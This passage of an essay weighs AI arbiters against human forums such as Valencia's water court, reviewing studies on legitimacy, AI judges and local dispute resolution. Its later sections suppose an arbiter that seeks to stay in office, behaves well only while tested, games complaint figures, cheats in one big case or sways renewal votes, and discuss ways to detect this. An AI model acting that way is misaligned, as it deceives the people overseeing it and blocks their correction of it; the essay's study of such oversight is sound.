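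A single rule does have advantages. A farmer with fields on two canals would have less to learn, and farmers on canals that share a river would have less to argue about. They could keep some of these advantages without giving up control if each ruling on a gap in the rules bound only the two men in the case, and lapsed as a precedent unless the canal's next annual meeting adopted it. Villages in the Italian Alps had a somewhat similar arrangement for centuries. They wrote their own codes for using common land, the *Carte di Regola*, which the regional government had to approve. An arbiter could fill the government's role by checking a canal's rules for conflicts with its neighbours' rights, without writing the rules itself.

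### Drafting a rule and deciding a case

AI could also help the annual meeting agree. Google DeepMind researchers led by Michael Henry Tessler ran an early test of a system called the Habermas Machine, which they described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). People in small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might support, and the system predicted how each member would rank them and chose the one that should do best overall. The members criticised that statement, and the AI revised it. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part across several experiments. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process than before.

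That is a modest lead over the human mediators, but it suggests that even a 2024 system could help farmers write an ordinance. It is much weaker evidence that an AI should decide their disputes. A drafter can leave out whatever people disagree about. Both farmers might sign a statement that everyone should look after his gate and that honest accidents deserve leniency, but that wouldn't settle who pays for the crop. A judge has to decide who pays, and one of the men will usually be worse off. The loser also can't reject the verdict and carry on as before, as people can with a draft.

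Seeking the answer most people will like makes sense when everyone is choosing a rule for the future, but it would be a bad way to decide a case. An unpopular farmer would lose whenever his neighbours wanted him to, even if his gate really had jammed.

A drafter can still have a lot of power over the rules. Suppose 100 farmers have to choose who bears the loss from a stuck gate, and they rank the options like this:

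| Number of farmers | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 40 | Owner pays | Both farmers split it | Common fund pays |
| 35 | Both farmers split it | Common fund pays | Owner pays |
| 25 | Common fund pays | Owner pays | Both farmers split it |

Making the owner pay beats splitting the loss by 65 votes to 35, splitting the loss beats the common fund by 75 to 25, and the common fund beats making the owner pay by 60 to 40. If the meeting votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. An AI that knew the farmers' preferences could therefore get any of the three rules adopted by choosing the order, even though every vote would be free and fair. The farmers would need to settle how they vote before they let the AI draft anything, for example by drawing lots for the order.

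## Whose decisions people accept, and whose they should

Even if the farmers vote fairly on a rule about stuck gates, the upstream farmer may refuse to pay when an arbiter applies it to him. The arbiter's legitimacy can be descriptive, meaning that people accept its authority, or normative, meaning that it has the right to decide. A charming syndic who takes bribes may be accepted for years without having that right, while an honest syndic from an unpopular family may have it and still not be accepted. Experiments can measure whether people accept an arbiter, but they can't establish that it has the right to decide.

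### A say in the case and a say in the verdict

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker distinguished two kinds of control over a dispute: control over the decision, which is the power to determine the result, and control over the process, which is the power to choose the evidence and arguments the result depends on. In mediation, the parties keep both. In Valencia's court, the two farmers give up control over the decision but keep much of their control over the process, because they tell the judges their own stories. An arbiter with a camera on every gate could take both kinds of control from them, because it could gather the evidence itself.

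Thibaut and Walker argued in 1978 that the best procedure depends on the kind of dispute. When people disagree about a fact and all want the truth, a neutral third party can control everything. When they disagree about how to divide something, they should control the process, since each knows their own circumstances best. By this theory, an arbiter could investigate the jammed gate by itself, but it should let the farmers argue their own cases about who bears the loss.

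Thibaut and Walker thought people valued control over the process mainly because it could affect the result. If so, nobody should care about a hearing before an arbiter that already knows everything. The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued instead that people want to know where they stand in their group, and judge this partly by how its authorities treat them. A judge who listens politely to a farmer shows him that he is a full member of the community, even if the farmer loses. In an experiment that Lind published with Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley in 1990, people who could give their opinion only after the decision thought the procedure fairer than people who couldn't give it at all did. Those who could speak beforehand thought it fairer still, so influence matters too.

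### Whether an AI's courtesy can show respect

A syndic's courtesy means something partly because he belongs to the community and could have been rude. If an AI is polite to everyone, the upstream farmer learns nothing from its courtesy about what his neighbours think of him. He would learn more if it were rude. If it interrupted tenants more often than landowners, the tenants would have good reason to feel insulted, at least by whoever set it up.

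But the farmers could show respect through the AI. Suppose they vote that nobody on the canal may lose a case without a hearing. The upstream farmer can then see that his neighbours think he deserves a hearing, whoever conducts it. Similarly, a ballot paper is only a printed form, but people who receive one can see that they are recognised as citizens. On this view, courtesy expresses the community's respect only if the community asked for it, so a software company's default politeness does not.

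Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same AI hearing, word for word. They would tell one group that its own members had insisted on the hearing, and the other that the company includes it in the product. If Lind and Tyler are right, people who lose in the first group should feel more respected than those who lose in the second.

### A day in robot court

The best-known experiments on AI judges tested whether a hearing before a machine matters to people, though they didn't separate these messages. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) had Americans read a story in which a man called John Smith lost in court. In the first study, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail before a drugs trial or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The second study used only the bail story.

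The stories differed in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether people could follow the reasoning. At the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. In the stories where people could follow the reasoning, a flowchart showed how much each factor had mattered. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

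| | First study | Second study |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | 1,710 | 5,086 |
| Effect of an algorithm instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Effect of a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Effect of reasoning people can follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second study, the benefits of a hearing and clear reasoning add up to 0.582, almost exactly the gap between human and algorithm. So an algorithm that offered both did about as well as a human who offered neither. This strengthens the case for an algorithmic arbiter where the alternative is an official who reads a file and sends a letter. It helps that case less in Valencia, where the syndics already hold hearings. The experiments found no sign that a hearing helps algorithms more than humans, so the human's advantage remains if both hold one.

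Chen and colleagues also estimated what explained the gap in the second study. Beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of it and beliefs about thoroughness 27%. Whether the judge understood John's perspective explained 12%, and whether John felt he had a chance to speak explained only 2%. The stories had described both judges as highly accurate, so participants apparently didn't believe this of the algorithm. An arbiter with a proven record might therefore win people over. But the researchers couldn't check the assumptions behind these estimates, and they didn't ask whether John felt like a respected member of his community, which is what Lind and Tyler thought mattered.

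The gap was about the same for the camera as for the prison sentence. However, none of the three stories involved people who had to go on living together. In two studies, with 1,384 and 596 participants, Watamura asked people in Japan about 46 kinds of legal dispute. Participants strongly preferred a human judge for disputes about personal relationships, which formed a separate group from disputes about institutions and procedures. A quarrel between two farmers could belong to either group, depending on whether the farmers see it as a breach of the ordinances or as one man cheating another.

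### A human signature

Later studies suggest that people mind an AI's decision much less if a person signs it. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, by Demir, Rose and colleagues, reports an online experiment in which 264 people rated a legal decision less fair, in both procedure and personal treatment, when they thought an AI had made it. They rated decisions made by a human and an AI together about as fair as human ones.

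The second result looks less reassuring in a larger study. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Adding a human reviewer closed the fairness gap between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the review was minimal, but closed only part of it among Black liberals. Perhaps people who distrust judges are less reassured by a judge's review, but the experiments don't establish this.

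Token human supervision can make people accept a bad algorithm, a danger Chen and colleagues call "human-washing". On the canal, syndics who read out the arbiter's answer without checking it might satisfy nearly everyone without making the verdict any more accurate. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, considers such hybrids a greater threat to human judgment than fully automatic decisions, because they can erode it from within.

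Giving reasons is a more honest way to win acceptance, provided the reasons are true. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, tested 4,250 people on three kinds of public decision and found that giving reasons made decisions seem fairer whether a human or a machine had made them.

For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues surveyed 488 Germans in June 2025 about an AI that replaced the judge and whose solution could be binding. They misleadingly called this legal mediation. Participants read about a landlord and a tenant who had each asked an AI for advice, failed to agree and gone to court, where another AI handled the case. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the benefits outweighed the risks was 3.28, just above the midpoint, compared with 3.29 for getting legal advice from an AI. They seem to have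 seen little difference overall between consulting an AI and having one in the judge's place.

Participants most often mentioned errors as a risk of the AI in court, followed by the lack of a human element. The main benefits they saw were savings in time and money, but some also expected less emotional strain without a human judge. People who thought AI was generally fair were more willing to accept the risks. Participants' opinions of Germany's courts made no detectable difference, so distrust of the courts doesn't seem to be why people want an AI judge.

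Attitudes may also depend on the country and on how much power the AI has. Flanagan and colleagues ran a nationally representative survey experiment in Kenya, described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey*. They found that people considered an AI law clerk's influence on a case no less legitimate than a human clerk's, though a clerk only assists a judge.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns imagined cases. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI in many fields. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and another 12% on experiments within surveys. People who rate John's hearing in a survey haven't lost a camera or spent a night in jail. The farmers need to know whether the loser pays, and whether he opens his gate on time next week. The Maryland mediation researchers came closer to measuring this when they counted how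 often people returned to court to enforce an outcome. A trial that assigned real small claims to human or AI judges could do the same.

### Who made the expert the boss

Even if such a trial found that people obeyed the arbiter more readily than the syndics, it would not show that they ought to. The political philosopher David Estlund warns against concluding that people are entitled to rule because they know better. "You might be correct," he writes in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what a farmer should eat without having any right to control his diet. For Estlund, power over others needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and superior knowledge doesn't provide one by itself.

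A supporter of the arbiter could say that somebody has to decide who pays for the crop. The syndics also bind farmers who voted against them, so they need an answer to Estlund's question too. They can answer that the farmers elected them and that each farmer had a vote. But much the same answer would be available for an arbiter that the farmers appointed by the same kind of vote. Estlund's point therefore defeats the claim that accuracy gives an arbiter authority, but not necessarily the claim that the farmers' vote does.

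Estlund also allows for some authority without actual consent. His example is a flight attendant who orders passengers to help the injured after a crash. A passenger can't escape the duty to obey by refusing to accept her authority, because refusing would itself be wrong. Similarly, in a flood, an arbiter that knew which gates to open in the next ten minutes might have authority over a farmer who had never agreed to it. An ordinary dispute over a stuck gate is different, because the farmer can reasonably ask to wait for the syndics on Thursday. Refusing the arbiter would be harder to defend if the only alternative were a forum that always ruled for the richest family.

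### When following orders helps

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a better argument for giving experts authority. He argued that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. One of his examples was an arbitrator. The two parties already have reasons to treat each other fairly, and the arbitrator works out what those reasons require.

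Suppose the upstream farmer would be right about what he owes in 70% of disputes, and the arbiter in 98%. If he always follows the arbiter, he does the right thing in 98% of them. If he follows it only when he agrees, he does what he would have done anyway and is right in 70%. So Raz thought a legitimate directive should replace a person's own reasoning, not just be one more thing to consider.

This seems to favour the superintelligent arbiter, but on Raz's account, authority extends only to particular people and subjects. The arbiter could have authority over flow measurements but not over whether to forgive a neighbour. Raz also made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. The upstream farmer might reasonably include his apology among these. A neighbour's compensation is harder to include, since the neighbour bears the loss if the farmer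 gets it wrong.

People also need some way to know whether the authority is helping them. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, raises two difficulties in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). A very capable authority may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. It may also anticipate and influence the figures by which people judge it. If the farmers judge their arbiter by the number of complaints, it could reduce that number by making complaining tedious. But a canal is much easier to assess than a national economy. The farmers can compare their harvests and quarrels with those on a similar canal that kept its syndics, provided the same arbiter doesn't collect both sets of figures.

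### A kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in a person's life. Good results therefore aren't enough for him. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but he depends on the master's mood and has to stay in his favour. Pettit tests a government by whether people who lose out can put it down to tough luck rather than somebody else's will over them. A farmer who lost before an arbiter that nobody could overrule would have no such assurance, even if the arbiter had always been gentle.

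Rost argues that a superintelligent authority would dominate people simply because it is so much more able than they are, so the usual remedy of reforming the institution wouldn't work. That seems too strong for a canal dispute, because intelligence is not the same as power. An arbiter that can only write opinions for the syndics has less power over a farmer than a much less intelligent machine that can lock his gate. But denying the arbiter control of the locks may not be enough if it can persuade the syndics to do anything.

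The company that runs the arbiter may also have unchecked power. If it can change the system overnight, the farmers depend on its goodwill even if the AI is no cleverer than a good lawyer. Pettit's view does not automatically favour the syndics either, because a family that controls their election dominates the other farmers in the same way, even if it treats them kindly.

### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

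Rost turned these and other theories into six tests and applied them to an imaginary superintelligent authority with limited powers. The authority would have a defined task, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Humans could override or dissolve it and would have to renew its mandate regularly. Rost assumed it would at least try to do its job.

| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
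|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and face consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though Rost calls this contested |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively challenge and control it? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
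| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels can't? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can everything else keep working if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

A structural failure comes from the gap in ability, not from any particular version of the technology. On subsidiarity, Rost expects people to keep giving a successful authority more to do. The farmers might give fence disputes to their arbiter because it did so well with water. It might exceed its powers during a flood, and they would approve afterwards because it had saved the harvest. A right to object may not stop this expansion. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed EU law went beyond what the EU needed to do. The European Commission withdrew the proposal but cited a lack of political support among governments.

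Rost's most useful finding is that several safeguards could fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, lawmakers can still question its head, check the inflation figures and appoint someone else. But people would need to understand a superintelligent authority's work to assess its reasons, hold it to account or challenge its decisions. If they can't understand it, one safeguard can't make up for another, and adding another committee of the same people doesn't help.

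It is less certain than Rost suggests that people would be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people merely lack the tools to see from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access, and expects the second kind from a superintelligence. But an answer that is hard to find may be easy to check. Perhaps only the arbiter would notice that the flow at 6.12 that morning had the pattern of a jammed gate, yet an engineer could confirm it once told. A prediction about how farmers will behave under a new rule in ten years would be much harder to check. Rost acknowledges that if people only lack the tools, the failure of legitimacy becomes a technical one.

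Failing the tests doesn't mean the arbiter is worse than the syndics. Rost treats all six as necessary conditions but admits that existing institutions don't meet them all perfectly either. He answers the objection that tests from democratic theory were bound to reject a superintelligence by showing that human institutions get mixed results on them. The reply is fair, but a community choosing a judge still has to compare the arbiter with the judges it could actually have.

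### Catching a biased arbiter

If the arbiter may not be well-meaning, the farmers have to look for bias or manipulation. The company that runs it might favour the upstream farmers because they are its largest customers. Or the AI might have picked up a goal of its own in training, such as staying on as arbiter.

Volokh's method of changing one detail of a case would catch simple prejudice, but a very capable arbiter could probably recognise a test and behave well until it was over. The farmers could look at its real rulings instead. Suppose the canal has 25 disputes a year between upstream and downstream farmers, and a fair judge would side with each group half the time. If the arbiter sided with the upstream farmers 60% of the time, the farmers would need records of about 194 disputes, or nearly eight years' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. If the same arbiter served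 200 such canals with the same bias, their combined records would reach that number in about two weeks.

Sharing an arbiter would therefore make widespread bias easier to find, as long as farmers on different canals shared their records. But the farmers wouldn't know whether a fair arbiter would rule for each side half the time, since upstream farmers get the water first and may be to blame more often. Counting rulings also wouldn't reveal an arbiter that ruled honestly in a thousand small cases and cheated in the one that decided who gets a new reservoir.

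Human judges have hidden faults too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct by defendants. Researchers found these mistakes by analysing data, and a spectator in court would probably have missed them. Villagers, though, often know why a judge might be biased without any data. They know whose daughter married the syndic's nephew, and they notice a new tractor. A superintelligent arbiter has no family ties for them to know about, and its owner's business interests may be hidden in a contract abroad.

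The farmers could hire a second AI from a different company to look for mistakes. If the two disagreed, the farmers could ask each for evidence they could check, such as a time in the flow records or a clause in the ordinances, rather than guess which AI was cleverer. This would work poorly if both AIs had the same faults or an incentive to agree. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) requires an AI-assisted process to be open enough for an opponent to probe and challenge it, and warns that people who understand AI may gain an unfair advantage. So the poorer farmer would need a capable AI on his side too.

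Under a stricter rule, no finding would count against a farmer unless a competent person could check it. The arbiter would then have to discard some correct findings because it couldn't prove them in terms people understood. People can also exploit clear reasoning. *Robot Court* gives the hypothetical example of a reckless driver who paints her car black after learning that a robot judge fines drivers of flashy cars more heavily. If the arbiter took a greased gate hinge as proof of care, a careless farmer would grease his just before the hearing. It would do better to ask whether he had looked after the gate all year.

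They also worried about hearings that change nothing and soothing but false explanations. The farmers could test for a sham hearing by having the arbiter decide some cases twice, with and without the farmer's testimony. If the rulings never differed, the hearings were having no effect. The arbiter might not be cheating, since it could already have known what the farmer would say, but the farmers should then stop telling people that speaking up might help them win.

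### What consent, exit and dismissal can repair

Farmers who have stopped trusting a syndic can vote him out without proving that he is biased. The same power would protect them against an arbiter whose faults they couldn't demonstrate, and it may be more useful than any of the tests.

Consent partly answers Estlund. If both farmers freely choose the arbiter for their dispute, neither can easily complain that nobody made it the boss. But a farmer who would lose his water by refusing hasn't chosen freely, and his children will inherit the arrangement without having agreed to it. Meliniotis doubts that agreement is enough even between businesses, and argues that English courts shouldn't enforce a fully autonomous AI's ruling on a construction dispute, because judging is a human practice of responsible judgment. That gives the state a reason to be careful about using its power to enforce AI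 rulings, but it is a weaker objection to two neighbours keeping their promise to follow one.

Exit protects people who can take their business elsewhere. An online shopper can avoid a site whose arbitrator always rules for the seller, but a farmer can't move his field to another canal. He could instead have the right to take his case to the syndics. But if either party could do this, anyone who expected the arbiter to discover his wrongdoing would go to the syndics. The canal community could change arbiters more easily, provided it owned the records and another company could read them.

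The power to dismiss comes closest to meeting Pettit's demand, because it makes the arbiter's position depend on the people it judges. It works best if the appointment lapses unless the farmers renew it, so that they don't have to organise a campaign to remove an arbiter everyone is used to. Ancient Rome limited its emergency dictators to six months, and Rost recalls that Cincinnatus resigned after resolving a military crisis in sixteen days. But Cincinnatus had to live among people who would have despised him for staying on, and a superintelligent arbiter might not care what anyone thought of it.

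The farmers would also need to vote on the version of the arbiter that was deciding their disputes. A syndic is the same man from one election to the next, whereas a company can replace the model behind an arbiter without changing its name. The contract could forbid updates until the new version had decided a set of the canal's old disputes and the farmers had looked at how its decisions differed. The arbiter would have to avoid influencing the vote, since it would have spoken to every farmer on the canal and might know exactly what each wanted to hear. It could also rule generously for undecided voters in the weeks before the election, so the community might send all new disputes to the syndics then.

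A simple majority could still misuse the vote. If 60 farmers lived upstream and 40 downstream, the 60 could keep renewing an arbiter that favoured them in every close case. The farmers could instead require a majority at each end of the canal, similar to Valencia's rule that syndics from the opposite bank propose the sentence. The arbiter would have to satisfy farmers at both ends, although those at either end could threaten to withhold their votes unless the others gave them more water.

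## How well local forums work, and whom they fail

Farmers who dismiss an AI arbiter go back to their own forum, so the quality of that forum matters. Valencia's water court is famous because it works well, but many villages have something much worse. Researchers have compared communities with and without a forum, and have run large experiments in Liberia and Bangladesh on improving how villagers settle disputes.

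### Forums in commons that lasted and commons that failed

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies that bore on Ostrom's principles. They drew 77 cases from the more detailed ones and noted whether each community had managed its resource well over the long term. In 42 cases they could tell both this and whether the community had a quick, cheap forum for disputes:

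| | Managed the resource well | Failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Had a forum | 26 | 8 |
| Had no forum | 2 | 6 |

76% of the communities with a forum succeeded, compared with 25% of those without one, though only eight communities had none. Success was more strongly linked to some other principles. When the people who watched for breaches were users or accountable to users, 27 of 28 communities succeeded, compared with only 2 of 10 when they were neither.

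These counts don't show that forums cause success. People who already trust each other may find it easier both to run a forum and to look after a forest. A failing resource can also destroy a forum. At Chilika Lake in eastern India, newcomers competed with traditional fishing communities, and the conflict led to four people being shot in 1999. The two groups had no workable way to settle disputes, but competition on that scale might have overwhelmed any forum.

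The bias could also run the other way, if communities set up forums because they are in trouble. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests that found the guarded ones in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forests were already degraded.

Communities with a forum also tend to follow Ostrom's other principles, which makes the forum's own effect hard to isolate. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases, splitting her eight principles into eleven. Successful communities had 8.7 of the eleven on average, and unsuccessful ones had 4.3. Of the 56 communities with enough information to tell, 42 had a forum. Only 27 cases had complete information. Among these, most of the combinations of principles associated with success included a forum, but no principle was enough by itself.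 The failures more typically lacked rules suited to local conditions, a fair link between work and benefits, accountable monitors and graduated penalties.

The two reviews also defined success differently. Cox and colleagues asked whether the resource had lasted, so a village whose forum always favoured the chief's family could count as a success if its forest was healthy. Baggio and colleagues also required an absence of conflict and distrust. That definition is closer to what a forum is for, but a village can also look peaceful because poor people are afraid to complain.

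### Eight days of training in Liberia

Two civil wars between 1989 and 2003 drove most rural Liberians from their homes, and many returned to find somebody else using their land. The courts were expensive and often corrupt. In 2009 and 2010, the UN's refugee agency and a Liberian charity taught more than 12,000 people to settle disputes themselves, in a randomised trial that Blattman, Hartman and Blair (2013) describe in *How to promote order and property rights under weak rule of law?*

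Officials nominated 246 towns and villages, and the researchers randomly chose 116 of them for training. According to J-PAL's *Preserving Peace in Rural Liberia through Alternative Dispute Resolution Trainings*, the money ran out before trainers reached the last 30, which joined the comparison group. The order of training was also random, so the 86 trained communities were still comparable with the other 160.

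In each trained town, about 15% of adults attended eight days of workshops over two months. They acted out quarrels and practised approaching the other side directly, controlling their anger and finding terms that let both sides save face. The trainers encouraged ordinary residents to mediate for their neighbours so that the chiefs wouldn't have a backlog of cases. They also told people not to look for an authority who would favour them, and to avoid the formal courts.

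Hartman, Blair and Blattman (2018), in *Engineering Informal Institutions*, compared the results after about one year and three years. An asterisk marks a difference that doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance:

| | One year: untrained towns | One year: effect of training | Three years: untrained towns | Three years: effect of training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Residents with an unresolved land dispute | 7.0% | −2.0 points | 2.4% | +0.2 points* |
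| Land disputes with threats, damage or violence | 55.4% | −2.4 points* | 47.6% | −19.3 points |
| Land disputes with property destruction | 18.6% | −5.1 points | 11.4% | −6.8 points |
| Land disputes with physical violence | 34.9% | −2.2 points* | 20.2% | −5.7 points* |
| Town leaders reporting a witch hunt | 1.5% | +2.3 points* | 1.1% | −0.8 points* |

After a year, people in the trained towns had settled more of their land disputes and destroyed less property than people elsewhere, but the evidence on other violence was weak. After three years they no longer settled more disputes, perhaps because they had already cleared the backlog from the war, but their land disputes were 41% less likely to involve threats, destruction or violence. The training never reduced the number of disputes.

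The bad effects were largest in the first year. Blattman and colleagues originally counted witch killings together with trials by ordeal, in which people test guilt by subjecting the accused to something dangerous or painful. They estimated a rise of 5.6 percentage points from a base of 1.9%, though the evidence was also weak. Hartman and colleagues suspected that encouraging people to settle matters informally had led some to punish outside the law. The rise had disappeared by the third year.

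People reported all of this themselves, and those who had attended peace workshops may have been reluctant to admit to a fight. Hartman and colleagues doubt that this reluctance explains the results, because the trained towns showed no change in several other attitudes the workshops had promoted, such as empathy.

The programme cost $1.2 million. Hartman and colleagues estimate that it prevented 1,269 acts of violence or property destruction, at $946 each, more than twice the average Liberian's annual income.

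Although the training made disputes less violent, after three years residents of the trained towns were slightly less confident about their boundaries and their right to pass on their land. Among people who weren't related to the town chief, an index of land security fell by 0.12 standard deviations. The paper's abstract says that politically connected residents felt more secure, but the estimated change for the chief's relatives is only 0.015, too small to distinguish from zero. These results suggest that the training left the people with the least influence a little more exposed. That needs confirming, because the researchers had collected data on connections to make such comparisons but hadn't specified this one in advance.

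The trial tested training and didn't set up a forum, so it supports Ostrom's sixth principle only indirectly. It does show that a short programme can make local settlement less violent for years, and that less violence doesn't guarantee fairer results.

### New courts with the same judge

In rural Bangladesh, people usually take a dispute to a shalish, a hearing before one or more powerful men of the village. A shalish takes about 50 days and costs the parties about $68. A judgment from a district court takes six years on average and costs $1,586, more than half of what a typical household spends in a year. But a shalish can enforce its decisions only through community pressure, and many people think it favours the rich. One resident told researchers that people sometimes pay to influence the verdict.

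The government tried to combine the strengths of both in village courts. The elected chair of the local council sits with four jurors, two nominated by each side. The parties can't use lawyers, the court records its decision, and the state can enforce it. The court can award up to about $900 but can't send anyone to prison. These courts had existed in law since 1976, but most were inactive. Mattsson and Mobarak (2023), in *Formalizing Dispute Resolution*, studied a programme that supplied staff, training and publicity to get them working. The researchers randomly assigned it to 178 of 267 unions, the smallest units of local government.

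The courts started working, and settled 12% of resolved disputes in the unions with the programme, compared with 3% elsewhere. But shalish still settled 63%, and the district courts received no fewer cases. 3ie's *Rural Institutional Innovation* (2020), an earlier brief on the trial, reported that people saw more harmony in their communities. In their later paper, Mattsson and Mobarak found some improvement in how people rated harmony between neighbours, but no systematic effect when they combined these ratings with related measures.

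People whose cases went to a village court reported lower costs, quicker decisions and better relations with the other side afterwards than people who used shalish, even when researchers compared similar households and disputes. But the public believed that shalish was cheaper and faster. Villagers might likewise keep going to the elders instead of an excellent AI arbiter because they assume the new service would be slow and expensive.

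The council chair's time also limited how many cases the village court could hear. Chairs already worked about 23 hours a week on disputes. In the unions with the programme, they gave 7 hours a week to the village court and 14 to shalish. Other village leaders can also hold a shalish, so it could handle far more cases than a court that needed the chair. An AI arbiter wouldn't have this limit, which is one of the clearest ways it could improve on a human forum.

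It also means that many people who went to the new court had their case heard by the same man who might have heard it in a shalish. Mattsson and Mobarak found no sign that chairs' favouritism was keeping people away, but they point out that a new court can't remove a bias that comes from its judge.

### Who gains from another place to go

An alternative that local leaders don't control may do more for people those leaders treat badly. The economists Bilal Siddiqi and Justin Sandefur studied Liberian paralegals, who give legal help without being fully qualified lawyers. *Delivering justice to the poor* reports that the paralegals encouraged marginalised groups to use the formal system, which improved the results of their cases and left their households better off.

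An invented case shows why the gains should go mainly to such people. A widow and her late husband's brother both claim a field worth 100. A court would award her 60, which is her fair share, but going to court would cost her 50 and leave her with 10. The village elders are the brother's friends and would give her only 20, but that is still more than 10, so she stays with them. If a free paralegal cuts her court costs to 10, she can go to court and keep 50. The brother gains nothing from the paralegal because he already expects 80 from the elders.

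Suppose his family lends her an ox every spring, worth 40 to her, and would stop if she went to court. Even with the paralegal's help, she would be left with 10. A free and perfectly fair AI arbiter would award her the full 60, but after losing the ox she would have 20, exactly what the elders offered. The arbiter would remove every cost except the one his family imposes. If they could also throw her out of her house, she would be better off not using the arbiter.

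Some outside courts have served local people well for a long time. Cox and colleagues describe irrigation communities in New Mexico that took disputes with each other to outside courts. Agreements those courts reached more than a century ago still govern how the communities share water. These disputes were between communities, though, and neither side controlled the other's livelihood the way the brother controls the widow's.

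### Keeping the peace at someone's expense

Critics of informal justice have worried about people like the widow for decades. In *Harmony Ideology* (1990), based on her study of a Zapotec village in Mexico, the anthropologist Laura Nader argued that an emphasis on harmony can be a form of control. Missionaries helped spread this emphasis under colonial rule, though the villagers also used it to keep the state out of their affairs. Nader was harsher about the enthusiasm for mediation in the United States. She thought mediation there pressed people with real grievances to compromise and treated their anger as the problem.

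The Liberian results fit her worry well. People in trained towns supported controlling emotions and avoiding violence more, and they made fewer threats, though those without connections felt less secure about their land. Some of them may have stopped protesting while their neighbours kept moving the boundaries. But threats and trampled crops also hurt poor people, and the trial can't show how many people gave up a just claim to keep the peace.

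Richard Abel, a law professor, argued in *The Politics of Informal Justice* (1982) that informal institutions could extend the state's control while appearing to reduce it. He said they reached disputes that no court would have heard and treated complaints against powerful groups as private misunderstandings. Suppose ten labourers each accuse the same landowner of underpaying them, and a mediator settles each case separately and in confidence. Each labourer may recover some wages, but none learns about the other nine. An AI mediator that kept every conversation secret would have the same fault, but one allowed to publish patterns could reveal the repeated accusations after the third complaint.

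In *Against Settlement* (1984), Owen Fiss objected to settlement between unequal parties and gave three reasons why a poor person may accept too little. She may not be able to afford to find out what her claim is worth, she may need money immediately, and she may not be able to pay for a trial. An arbiter that was free, gave accurate advice and ruled the same day would largely remove all three problems, so on this point Fiss's argument favours the arbiter over local mediation.

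Hartman and colleagues add that powerful people may use informal settlement to keep others away from a forum that would treat them more fairly. This is one form of capture, in which powerful members control a forum and use it for their own ends. If they can persuade the whole village that going to court is shameful, they don't have to bribe anyone. The Liberian trainers' advice to avoid the courts was sensible where the courts were corrupt, but it could also help a chief who wanted to keep every case to himself.

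Defenders of informal justice reply that the critics compare it with courts that poor people can't reach. A Bangladeshi labourer who gives up on shalish would have to find $1,586 and wait six years for a careful public judgment. Courts are also unequal. The law professor Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that people and companies who are frequently in court have large advantages over those who go only once. Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer objected in 1985 that Fiss treated reconciliation as merely buying peace, when many communities regard it as a way of doing justice.

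These are good reasons to keep local settlement, but not to make it the only choice. The widow may sincerely prefer to reconcile with her brother-in-law. We can be more confident that she does if she could have taken her claim elsewhere without losing the ox.

### What an honest judge would cure

An AI arbiter has no relatives to favor and no use for a bribe, so it would remove two common reasons for a biased verdict, as long as nobody had bought the company that ran it. A richer party could still bribe a witness, such as an old man whose memory is the only evidence of where a boundary lies.

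The arbiter could also hear people whom the elders leave out. In one Liberian town, the elders met about a dispute over school land without inviting a respected elderly schoolteacher, who had lived there for twenty years but wasn't "from" the town. He could have given evidence to an AI by telephone without an invitation. A woman whose customs forbid her to speak in front of the elders could do the same, if she had a telephone that her husband didn't control.

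But a hearing doesn't help someone much if the rules exclude them. Customary land systems in Liberia have tended to give more secure rights to older men and the largest ethnic group. An arbiter that applied such rules faithfully would hear the schoolteacher's case and still rule that a newcomer has no claim. It could instead enforce a national law on equal rights, but that would override the community's rules. I think supporters of local rule-making should accept this when a rule denies some members any say in changing it, because those members can't get rid of it from within the community.

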